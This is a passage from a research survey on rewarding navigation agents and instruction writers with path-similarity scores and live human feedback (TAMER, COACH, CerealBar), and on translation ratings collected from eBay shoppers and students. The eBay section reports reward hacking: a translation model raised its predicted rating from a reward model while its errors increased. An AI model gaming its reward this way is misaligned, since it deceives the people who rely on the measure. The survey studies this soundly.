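This matters once the score is used as a reward. Every nDTW score is positive, so without a baseline the update makes every instruction more probable, including the bad ones. If the developers subtract the average of the two scores, 0.85, the instruction that left its follower short of the card gets about +0.08 and the one that led to the goal gets about −0.08. Stopping short lowers the score even less in longer plans. In a plan of twenty cells, a path that misses only the last one still scores 0.98, although the follower doesn't reach the card.

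Ilharco and colleagues use the same threshold to define success, so both followers in the example succeed by their rule and the conflict disappears. The conflict remains in CerealBar, where a follower has to step onto a card to select it. A variant called SDTW multiplies nDTW by 1 for a success and by 0 for a failure. Under the strict rule, the detour keeps its 0.77 and the near miss gets 0. This ranks the followers correctly, but it gives every failure the same score and so loses part of what a continuous score was supposed to add.

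To check nDTW against human judgment, Ilharco and colleagues showed nine raters sets of one blue path and five orange ones on an irregular grid. The raters imagined telling a robot to take the blue path, then ranked the orange paths by which they would prefer it to take. nDTW agreed with their rankings better than the final distance to the goal did in 254 sets and worse in 9. But the raters were ranking on the premise that the robot should take the blue path. Someone who only wants a card collected might rank the paths differently.

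### Agents that learn to stay on the route

Two experiments from 2019 used path similarity as a training reward. Both build on Room-to-Room, a collection of written directions through photographed houses. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues observed in *Stay on the Path* (2019) that every route in Room-to-Room is the shortest way to its goal, so an agent that ignores most of the directions but finds the goal will appear to have followed them. They joined routes end to end to make Room-for-Room, in which the average route is about 20 metres long but its start and goal are only about 10 metres apart.

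They also introduced a similarity score, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Its coverage part, PC, averages how close the agent came to each point of the planned route. The other part lowers the score if the agent's path is longer or shorter than that coverage would require:

$$\mathrm{CLS} = \mathrm{PC} \cdot \frac{E}{E + |E - L_Q|}, \qquad \mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-d(r_i,Q)/d_{th}}, \qquad E = \mathrm{PC} \cdot L_R$$

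$L_R$ and $L_Q$ are the lengths of the plan and the path, $m$ is the number of points in the plan, and $d(r_i,Q)$ is the distance from a plan point to the nearest point of the path. In the grid example, CLS is 0.78 for the follower who stopped short and 0.52 for the one who made the detour, so CLS has the same problem as nDTW. CLS also ignores order. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If the robot visits the same places in reverse order, it gets the same score without delivering the newspaper.

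Jain and colleagues trained one agent with a goal reward, which it earned for getting closer to the goal and stopping near it. They trained another with a path reward, which it received only at the end and which consisted of 1 for success plus its CLS. In houses that neither agent had seen in training, the path-reward agent had an average CLS of 34.6%. The goal-reward agent averaged 20.4%, slightly below the 22.3% of a random walk. The path-reward agent also stopped a little closer to the goal on average, at 8.08 metres instead of 8.45, but succeeded less often, 26.1% of the time instead of 28.6%.

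The researchers then removed all but the last five tokens of each instruction. The agent with the goal reward still scored 20.4%, so it had hardly been using the rest. The agent rewarded for following the route fell from 34.6% to 25.3%. This is the best evidence in the study that this reward makes an agent pay more attention to language.

Ilharco and colleagues rewarded each move by how much it raised the agent's nDTW, with a bonus at the end for stopping near the goal. Because the reward comes after every move, the agent learns at once when it has left the route. The gains add up to the final score minus the starting score. On Room-for-Room, nDTW was 30.4% with this reward and 26.9% with a goal reward, while success was almost the same, at 28.5% and 28.7%. In both experiments, the path reward raised the agents' path scores but did not make them better at reaching their destination.

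Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later argued in *ActiveVLN* that rewards based on expert routes restrict an agent's ability to discover other plausible routes. They rewarded their follower only when it stopped within 3 metres of the goal, and counted an attempt as a failure once it was more than twice as long as the expert's route. On Room-to-Room, this training raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.1%, so a follower can improve considerably without a reward for keeping to the planned route.

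How often success and similarity disagree also depends on the follower. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested an OpenAI model that had no special training for navigation. The model's successful runs had a median nDTW of about 90%, but roughly one in eleven scored below 50%. One run detoured back to the kitchen and ended 0.7 metres from the goal, with an nDTW of 27.5%.

All these experiments concern agents that follow instructions, not systems that write them for people. When an agent follows a written route, training changes the policy that chose the moves, whereas the writer of an instruction affects the path only through how another person interprets it.

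### Rewards for the writer

Nobody appears to have trained an instruction writer on how closely a person's path matches the plan. The nearest attempts use artificial followers. *FOAM* (2022) adjusted the writer during training based on how well an artificial follower performed on labelled data.

In *LaF-GRPO*, Zhao, Wang and Li (2025) trained a model to give blind pedestrians directions one step at a time. A language model that cannot see the surroundings reads each instruction and predicts the direction and distance a person would walk and whether they would notice a hazard warning. The reward adds a fixed amount for each of these three predictions that exactly matches the reference. An instruction with the right direction but the wrong distance therefore still gets part of the reward, which is more informative than a single yes or no. However, a distance that is almost right adds nothing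 to the reward, and the method scores individual steps rather than whole paths.

The effect of this reward is hard to isolate because Zhao and colleagues also rewarded similarity to the wording of reference instructions, as measured by METEOR, and then used METEOR to evaluate the results. In unfamiliar towns, when the larger of their two models had to work out directions and distances itself, the additional training raised METEOR from 0.526 to 0.535, while BLEU, another measure of overlap with the reference wording, fell from 9.7 to 9.0. Neither score measures whether a blind person would find the way more easily.

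Such experiments are rare partly because they require a lot of resources. *VTInstructor* (2026) trained without a follower because running one took too many resources, and proposed simple success-or-failure feedback as future work.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping*, did test descriptions with a follower. One model describes a recorded route and then tries to follow its own description. The researchers keep the description for training only if the model ends within 3 metres of the goal and its path is efficient enough. They measure efficiency by dividing the shortest possible distance by either the distance travelled or the shortest distance, whichever is larger. The detour on the grid would score 4/6, or 0.67.

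This is still a yes-or-no filter, but it can reject a description that works only after a long search. It does not require a particular route. Success on one navigation benchmark rose from 52.9% to 68.6%. On another, nDTW, which measures how closely a path matches a reference path, rose from 62.4% to 70.6%, although the filter did not check for similarity.

A model that tests its own descriptions might develop wording that only it understands. Li and colleagues provide some evidence against this. Navigation models they trained on the model's descriptions succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 36.8% for identical models trained on another system's descriptions of the same routes. The comparison did not include people, so it does not show how well people can follow the descriptions.

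### Words, blame and harmless detours

A path score is still one number for the whole instruction, so every word of "turn left and go to the yellow star" gets the same credit. The pairing used to compute DTW also shows where the follower left the plan, which could help identify the words involved. A departure at the first turn would point to "left", and one near the end to "star". But the developers would need to know which words describe which part of the route, and the score doesn't include that information.

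The score also doesn't show who was at fault. A follower who turns left where the plan goes right may have carefully followed a wrong instruction or carelessly followed a correct one, and the score is the same in both cases if the rest of the path is the same. The answers to the questions in CerealBar can help, because a follower who looks at the overhead view may notice that they turned the wrong way.

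Some departures from the plan are harmless. Suppose the plan goes two cells east and then two north, and the follower goes two north and then two east. Both routes take four moves and end on the same cell, but DTW is 8 and nDTW is 0.59, lower than for either follower in the earlier example. An instruction to fetch the card in the north-east corner would be adequate here, but its reward would depend on which route the follower happened to take, so a writer trained on this reward might learn to specify every turn.

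Sometimes the path itself matters. Jain and colleagues mention search-and-rescue robots, for which the direct path may lead through an area in danger of collapse. In CerealBar, the planner picks a short route mainly to save moves, so most of the time only the cards matter.

The score is most useful with followers who explore until they find the card, because they succeed whether or not the instruction mentions the landmark. In an invented example, paths average an nDTW of 0.95 with the landmark and 0.75 without it, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. With eight instructions of each kind, the difference between the averages would be two standard errors. If harmless detours raised the standard deviation to 0.3, it would take eighteen of each kind.

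Even this would not fully solve the problem in Kojima and colleagues' system. The follower's path matches itself perfectly, so relabelling would still give the vague instruction full credit as a description of the detour. The developers would also have to discard relabelled paths that are much longer than necessary, or give them less weight.

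## Approval and disapproval given while an agent acts

A path score is given after the walk ends and covers the whole instruction. Someone watching an agent move can press a button for "good" or "bad" along the way, and the timing of the press helps show which movement caused it. To use that timing, developers have to assume how long people take to react. They also have to assume what people compare the agent with when they judge it, and two earlier methods, TAMER and COACH, make different assumptions about this. Both inspired the system that Suhr and Artzi built for CerealBar.

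### Predicting the trainer's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent receives no other reward. From the presses it learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how the trainer would react to action $a$ in situation $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

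$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

Most reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest total future reward. Knox and Stone consider this unnecessary because the trainer has already considered the action's later effects. Suppose the agent has to walk away from its goal to get round a wall. A reward for reaching the goal would come many steps later, and the algorithm would have to work out that the start of the detour deserved part of it. A trainer who sees the wall can press "good" at the first step. The press directly labels that step, so learning to predict it is ordinary supervised learning.

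Adding up future approval can make an agent behave worse. If a trainer praises every step toward the goal and ignores steps back, an agent that maximises total praise will do better by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such loops appeared when the learner treated human feedback as an ordinary reward.

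TAMER doesn't update its predictions when the trainer presses no button, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval instead of trying actions at random. Disapproval lowers the prediction for an action until another action's is higher, and the agent then tries that one. This is enough as long as the trainer can recognise bad actions. If a better action exists that the trainer doesn't know about, the agent needs some other way to discover it.

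It is easy to tell which action a press refers to when the agent acts every few seconds. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a person reacts, several actions have passed. Knox and Stone therefore divide each press among recent actions according to how likely each was to have caused it. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

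$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The Mountain Car experiments treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The action before it overlaps with 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window and gets a credit of 0.25. The two actions before that get 0.375 each. The model then predicts the trainer's reaction to this weighted mixture of actions, and the difference between the prediction and the actual press is used to correct the model.

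Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by giving approval or disapproval during play. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do it and had learned practically nothing by the third. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better.

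### Judging an action against the agent's habits

TAMER works best if the trainer reacts to the same action in the same way throughout. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers instead raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this.

MacGlashan and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, the worker rated the dog on a slider from −50 for punishment to +50 for reward.

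For the first two walks, a script made each dog behave as its worker had been led to expect. On the third, it made every dog take the alright route, so all the workers judged the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had previously behaved worse and to punish it otherwise. They were judging the step against the dog's usual behaviour, so their feedback depended on the dog's policy.

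To describe such feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the agent would usually do. Suppose crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that always crosses the green, 6 − 6 = 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route.

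This explains some habits of trainers. They praise a new skill and gradually stop once the agent has learned it, because the advantage of an action falls to zero as the agent starts to take it every time. They may also reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later, which guides the agent's improvement even when it is still far from the ideal.

The ratings do not fit the formula exactly, though. A dog that repeats its usual detour should get zero, but the workers gave it an average of −18.3. This was lower than the average for the dog whose performance had got worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the workers punished the dog for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but much weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

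MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It multiplies the trainer's feedback $f$ by the gradient of the log-probability of the action, as the basic update does with the reward. The trainer in effect subtracts the baseline by judging the action against what the agent usually does. If the feedback equals $Q$ or the advantage, the update on average follows the gradient of the agent's expected reward, and the method converges to a local optimum.

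### A memory of recent actions

TAMER deals with delay by dividing up each press. COACH uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. At each step the agent updates the trace $e$, and when feedback arrives it moves its parameters along the trace:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, f \, e$$

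The number $d$ allows for a person's reaction time, so the newest action in the trace is the one from $d$ steps ago. The decay $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an action has half the influence of the one after it.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on its camera images. They set $d$ to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer used a game controller to give −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so an action's influence fell to about a fifth within a second. For +4, they set it to 0.9999, so more than four-fifths remained after a minute. The trainer could thus approve of a single movement or a long sequence.

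The long trace let the trainer borrow a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

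The researchers traced the forgetting to how TAMER uses presses. In one test, they wanted the robot to stay put whenever it saw the ball, and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. To teach it to stay, they pressed many times in quick succession, which added up to a large reward. The model might then have predicted, for example, a reward of 10 for staying and 4 for moving. When the robot saw both objects and correctly stayed, the trainer pressed once, for a reward of 1. Because this was less than predicted, TAMER lowered its prediction for staying until it fell below the one for moving forward, and the robot drove off after being praised for staying. With COACH, any positive press makes the action more probable.

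All the robot's lessons came from one person, a co-author of the study, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for. The comparison therefore shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer but gives little evidence about ordinary ones. The convergence result should also be read with caution, because Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it assumes. They proved that an episodic variant converges for all three.

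Later data from a much larger group give some support to the idea that trainers' standards shift. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), fifty people with no training in the method watched agents play three games and rated them continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. Ji and Chen examined these recordings in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. They think that trainers welcome exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for its goal. But their plots don't show when the ratings were given, so plain inconsistency could also explain the differences.

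Their remedy, which is useful in either case, is to compare ratings only within five-second windows, on the assumption that a person's standard hardly changes in so short a time. If one piece of behaviour gets 0.6 and another gets 0.2 in the same window, the model learns that the first was better, but not how good either was in absolute terms. Differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties.

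### Two buttons in CerealBar

In Suhr and Artzi's version of CerealBar, a person leads and the agent follows. The person types an instruction such as "go round the pond and take the red square", and the agent moves forward or backward, turns left or right, and chooses when to stop. Every instruction can be new, so the agent has to learn how language relates to movement in general, whereas TAMER and COACH teach one task at a time.

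Ten neural networks vote on the agent's next movement, and the probability of each movement rises steeply with its number of votes. If seven vote to go forward and three to turn left, the agent goes forward about 98% of the time. The agent therefore explores little, and users mostly judge movements that already get the most votes.

Users can press "good" or "bad" at any moment and as often as they like. A third button, "reboot", ends a hopeless attempt before the agent strays too far. It also cancels pending instructions and counts as a "bad" at the end of the attempt. All of this feedback is explicit, but nobody asks users to judge any particular movement.

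The rule that turns presses into rewards is simple. Action $i$ starts at time $t_i$, and press $j$ comes at time $u_j$ with a value $f_j$ of +1 or −1. The reward for the action is

$$r_i = \operatorname{sgn} \sum_{j:\; t_i < u_j - 0.2 \,\le\, t_{i+1}} f_j$$

Suhr and Artzi shift each press 0.2 seconds earlier and assign it to the action under way at that moment. They then add up the presses for each action and keep only the sign of the total. Three presses of "good" and one of "bad" give +1, the same as a single "good". One of each gives zero, and the action produces no training example.

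Users give no feedback on many actions. They may want to see where a turn leads before deciding whether it was a mistake. Suhr and Artzi therefore assign an action without a reward the next reward given within eight actions, if there is one. They took the idea from eligibility traces, but they keep the reward at full size and do not assign it to actions that already have their own.

In this invented example, the agent should go left round a pond. It starts a new action every second: it turns left, walks forward, wrongly turns right and walks forward again. The user presses "good" at 2.1 seconds and "bad" at 3.6 seconds. The last column shows what a trace with the same 0.2-second shift and $\lambda = 0.5$ would give, summed over both presses.

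| Action | Start | Reward from presses | After propagation | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.0 s | none | +1 | +0.375 |
| Forward | 1.0 s | +1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Turn right | 2.0 s | none | −1 | −0.5 |
| Forward | 3.0 s | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The user presses "good" just after the agent has begun the wrong turn. Moving the press back to 1.9 seconds correctly assigns the praise to the step before the turn. Moving the "bad" press back to 3.4 seconds assigns the blame to the last step, and propagation extends it to the turn that caused the problem. The last step gets as much blame as the turn, although going forward may have been reasonable once the agent faced the wrong way. With the trace, the last step gets more blame than the turn, and the two correct actions also get some.

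The result depends on the delay. If the user had taken 0.3 seconds longer to press "good", the corrected time would be 2.2 seconds, and the wrong turn would get +1. Researchers disagree about how long people take to respond. The minimum is close to 0.2 seconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds faster. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical range at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In the GUIDE study, Zhang and colleagues tested their games on themselves and chose one second for two search games and two seconds for bowling. They note that earlier studies used different windows, and the one they used for a TAMER baseline in bowling ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Part of the variation probably comes from what people are reacting to, since spotting a collision takes less time than deciding whether a route makes sense.

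Suhr and Artzi check some button presses against the game. They don't apply a "bad" for stopping to earlier actions, perhaps because an agent that stops too soon may have walked correctly until then. If the agent gets a "bad" for stepping on a card, they discard everything it did afterwards in that attempt. If a user presses "good" for an action that results in cards that don't match, they discard that example too because, by the rules of the game, something went wrong. They developed these exceptions by looking for common mistakes in the data, so other applications would need their own.

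The simple rule gave a reward to 63.1% of actions, and adding propagation and the exceptions raised this to 82.2%. A manual check of 100 instructions found that about 7.0% of rewards were wrong, no more than before, so inherited rewards were about as reliable as direct ones in this sample.

Workers were given a financial incentive to provide such dense feedback, an incentive that users of an ordinary product do not have. They could join a group with a 50% higher bonus per game only if they gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions, and they lost their place if they fell below that rate for two rounds.

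### Old judgments of a new agent

After each round, Suhr and Artzi retrain the agent from scratch on the original demonstrations and all the feedback so far. They treat each action as a separate example with its own immediate reward. One justification for this, from TAMER, is that a user who presses "bad" at a turn has already considered where the turn leads, so the algorithm has less need to do so.

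Examples from earlier rounds carry the inverse propensity weight, with a cap:

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{P_\theta(a \mid s)}{P_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s)}\right)$$

As in Kojima and colleagues' system, failures lose influence as they become less probable. The cap keeps the agent from overfitting to its successes. Unlike in that system, praise can also lose influence. For example, if the probability of a praised action falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its weight is 0.2. Demonstrations always have a reward of +1 and a weight of 1.

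The weight corrects for changes in what the agent does, but not for changes in what users expect. If people judge an agent against its past behavior, they may call a clumsy detour "good" in the first round but not in the eleventh, yet the early example stays in the data as a success. The weight removes such examples only to the extent that the new agent has stopped behaving that way. Suhr and Artzi did not test whether users' standards shifted.

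Over the experiment, the share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the share that received negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. COACH's account of trainers predicts less praise for an agent that has mastered its task. The rise doesn't refute that account, because workers had a financial reason to keep giving feedback and each new instruction was a new test.

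### Eleven rounds, and how much the users learned

The main experiment ran for eleven rounds and 3,368 games. The game logs contain no correct answers, so Suhr and Artzi paid workers to watch replays of 800 instructions per round and judge whether the agent had carried them out. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, mostly in the first six rounds, and the average game score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. The share of games in which the leader agreed that the agent had completed all its tasks rose from 27.7% to 59.8%.

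The accuracy figures count every rebooted instruction as a failure. Users rebooted 15.2% of instructions in the first round and 8.7% in the last. Excluding these instructions gives an accuracy of about 79% for the first round and 90% for the last. By the last round, users gave up on fewer instructions, and the agent made fewer mistakes on those it finished.

The users had also had eleven rounds to learn. In a further round, Suhr and Artzi brought back the first agent and randomly assigned each game to it or to the final agent, without telling users which they were playing with. The first agent now reached 70.4%, up from 66.7% at the start, although it had not changed. The final agent reached 83.6%. The users' learning therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the total 16.9-point gain, or about a fifth. The remaining 13.2 points are the difference between the two agents with the same users at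 the same time, and are the best estimate of what the feedback taught the agent.

The figure of one fifth is approximate, because the test used 400 judged instructions per agent, which gives the 3.7-point gain a standard error of two to three points. The 13.2-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

When Kojima and colleagues made the same check on their instruction writer, experienced followers did no better with the first model than beginners had. People can be expected to adapt more when they give the instructions, because a leader can choose which tasks to hand over and how to word them, while a follower has to cope with whatever the system writes. The leaders did change their habits. Instructions that mentioned several cards, which were hard for the agent, fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of the total, while those with a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%. References to landmarks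 such as trees and ponds fell from 17.9% to 13.5%. The average length stayed at about 8.6 tokens. Leaders also walked less themselves and left more of the walking to the agent, so they were not simply being cautious.

Suhr and Artzi tested the agent on a fixed set of instructions from games between people, which its users could not influence. They scored it on whether it selected the same cards as the human follower, with deductions for stopping in a different place. The score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4. The gain is smaller than in live games, but it confirms that some of what the agent learned carries over to other people's instructions. All 108 workers were from English-majority countries. The study did not bring in a new group of workers near the end, so it did not measure how newcomers would have fared with an agent trained on other people's habits.

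Replays also showed that six of seven types of error became significantly rarer. The exception was inefficient execution, in which the agent completes the task by a roundabout route. A user who sees the agent heading for the right card may have little reason to press "bad", just as followers in Kojima and colleagues' game had little reason to complain about an instruction that made them take extra steps.

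### Five versions side by side

A second experiment, which cost $16,769, compared five versions of the method over five rounds. In each round, every version played 200 games, and each worker rotated through the versions in random order.

| Version | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Presses with propagation | 70.6% at the start, 80.3% in round three |
| Simple reward | Presses without propagation | 78.1% in round three, then caught up |
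| No negative feedback | Only "good" presses, with propagation | 76.8% in round four, when the full method had 81.0% |
| Fewer demonstrations | Presses with propagation, and a quarter of the initial demonstrations | 34.8% at the start, 64.2% in round five |
| Demonstrations only | Further games between people in place of presses | Similar to the full method over three rounds |

Propagation gave about 30% more actions a reward, but it made learning only slightly faster, and only for a round or so. Suhr and Artzi say that their early trials had suggested a larger benefit. One likely reason for the small effect is that the extra examples come from the same attempts as the existing ones. If the agent already has a +1 for the second step toward a red square, another +1 for the first step adds little new information. A second week of ordinary play, with other instructions and maps, probably adds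 more than a cleverer way of dividing the first week's presses among actions. The faster start still has some value, since users have to put up with the weaker agent until it improves.

The comparison with demonstrations agrees with what Kojima and colleagues found for writing instructions. The full method reached the same accuracy as the version that learned only from demonstrations, with fewer than half as many demonstrations. Collecting the rest of its data did not require games between people. The version with few demonstrations improved the most, by nearly 30 points, but after five rounds it was still below the level at which the others had started.

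Of the changes to the feedback itself, leaving out negative feedback did the most damage. The version without it learned more slowly from about round three, and users praised it less, criticised it more and rebooted it more often. This happened even though users in the main experiment criticised only one action in ten at first and fewer than one in twenty by the end. Criticism is useful despite being rare because it identifies situations in which the agent's preferred action is wrong, whereas praise mostly goes to things the agent already does. For example, an agent that always turns the wrong way at a pond never receives a "good" there from which it could learn the right way. The effect may have taken three rounds to appear because the initial demonstrations outnumbered the new examples until then.

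Suhr and Artzi's setup for this version probably makes the loss look larger. They deleted the negative presses before propagating rewards. In the timeline by the pond, deleting the "bad" leaves both the wrong turn and the step after it without a reward. If the agent then finds its way back and the user presses "good" within the next eight actions, both receive a +1. The agent therefore misses the criticism and is also rewarded for some of its mistakes. A version that deleted the criticised actions altogether would separate these two effects.

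Users of this version still had a "bad" button and did not know that their criticism went unused. They might have behaved differently with only a "good" button, for instance by withholding praise more deliberately. Suhr and Artzi leave that comparison to future work.

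## Asking users for more than yes or no

A five-star rating can carry up to 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of five), compared with one bit for a choice of "good" or "bad", and a corrected sentence can carry far more. How much of this information developers receive depends on whether people use the extra options to judge the system's output and on how many people respond.

### Stars and searches on eBay

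eBay machine-translated English product titles into Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations. A shopper who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and a five-star rating scale. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles. About 58% of the titles averaged five stars.

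Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), and they barely agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most titles are strings of keywords, which probably makes their translations hard to grade. Three other annotators had the easier job of accepting or rejecting a shopper's rating. They agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.45, but accepted only 42.3% of the ratings, mostly high ones. Shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the first three annotators rated 4.66 on average. The shoppers may have been rating the picture, the beans or the purchase, and some may have rated in bad faith.

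The translation model had not previously been trained on product titles, and it started with a BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) of 28.4. Training with the stars as rewards lowered the score to 28.2, as did training with randomised stars. Another version also used a reward model trained on the shoppers' ratings. The predicted rating of its translations rose by about 1.5 points, but its BLEU score stayed at 28.4 and its error rate rose from 57.6 to 64.3, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

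The researchers then trained the model to imitate only the translations with five stars, and BLEU rose to 34.4. Training on a random selection of the same number of translations gave 34.2, and training on all of them gave 34.5, so the stars had contributed nothing. The model had improved by learning from eBay's existing translation system how to translate product titles. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later cited this case as an example of feedback so noisy that it may prevent learning completely.

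The shoppers' searches were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, Kreutzer and colleagues compared its words with the query. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" ("bicycle lock"). The system found an English title containing "lock" but translated the word back as "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The translated title therefore contained only one of the two query words and scored 0.5.

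In training, each word of a translation gets a reward of 1 if it was in the query and 0 if it was not, so "candado" gets 1 and "cerradura" gets 0. A star rating would give every word in the title the same credit, whereas the search shows which word the shopper would have used and requires no extra effort from them. A title made up only of query words would get a perfect score, but Kreutzer and colleagues prevented this by combining the reward with imitation of the existing translations.

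Imitation alone raised the share of query words that appeared in the titles from 46.0% to 63.2%, and adding the word rewards raised it to 68.1%. But BLEU was 34.4 with imitation alone and 34.5 with the word rewards, so nearly all of the six-point BLEU gain over the starting model came from imitation. The feedback mainly taught the model to use shoppers' vocabulary, which is useful in a search engine but a much smaller benefit than the overall gain suggests.

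### Agreement and standardized ratings

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected ratings of 800 English translations of sentences from German transcripts of TED talks. The raters were university students who were fluent in both languages and had instructions for the task. Sixteen rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better of two translations or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, to test whether students judged them the same way both times.

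People use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater gives an average of 2 and a lenient rater an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A 3 is then high praise from the strict rater and criticism from the lenient one. Standardizing corrects for this by subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by the rater's own standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean of this rater's scores}}{\text{standard deviation of this rater's scores}}$$

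The strict rater's 3 becomes +1 and the lenient rater's 3 becomes −1. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Type of judgment | Between raters | Same rater, repeated items |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five points, standardized | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choice between two | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Five points, standardized, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
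| Choice between two, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The students found comparing translations slightly easier than grading them, as many people assume. They also seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, although with so few raters the difference could be due to chance. The students who compared agreed with each other no better than those who graded. It is hard to choose between two translations that are similar or equally bad, and "no preference" does not show whether both were good or both were bad.

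*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) distinguishes two problems with human ratings: variance, where people give different ratings to the same output, and skew, such as when someone rates everything poorly. Standardizing each person's ratings corrects skew but does not make an erratic rater consistent. It also needs several ratings from each person, so it can't help with a shopper who rates a single title. And it assumes that everyone sees outputs of similar quality. If one person got mostly bad translations, their low average would be accurate, and standardizing would hide how bad the translations were.

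To train the translation system, Kreutzer and colleagues standardized the students' scores, averaged them for each translation and trained a reward model on the averages. The reward model could then score any number of new translations. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the five-point ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without the reward model, gave a BLEU of 27.5.

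When the researchers replaced the students' scores with scores computed from reference translations, BLEU rose by only 0.1, to 28.2, so noise in the students' judgments did little harm. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled the agreement between raters but did not improve the translations. The small number of ratings was a much greater limitation, since computing a score for every new translation raised BLEU to 32.5.

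However, the reward model also learned from 90,000 translations of other texts with automatically computed scores, which made up about four-fifths of its training batches. The comparison did not include a version trained only on these automatic scores, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings. It also did not include a version trained on unstandardized ratings, so it is unclear whether standardizing, which clearly improved agreement, also helped training.

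### Correct, partially correct or wrong

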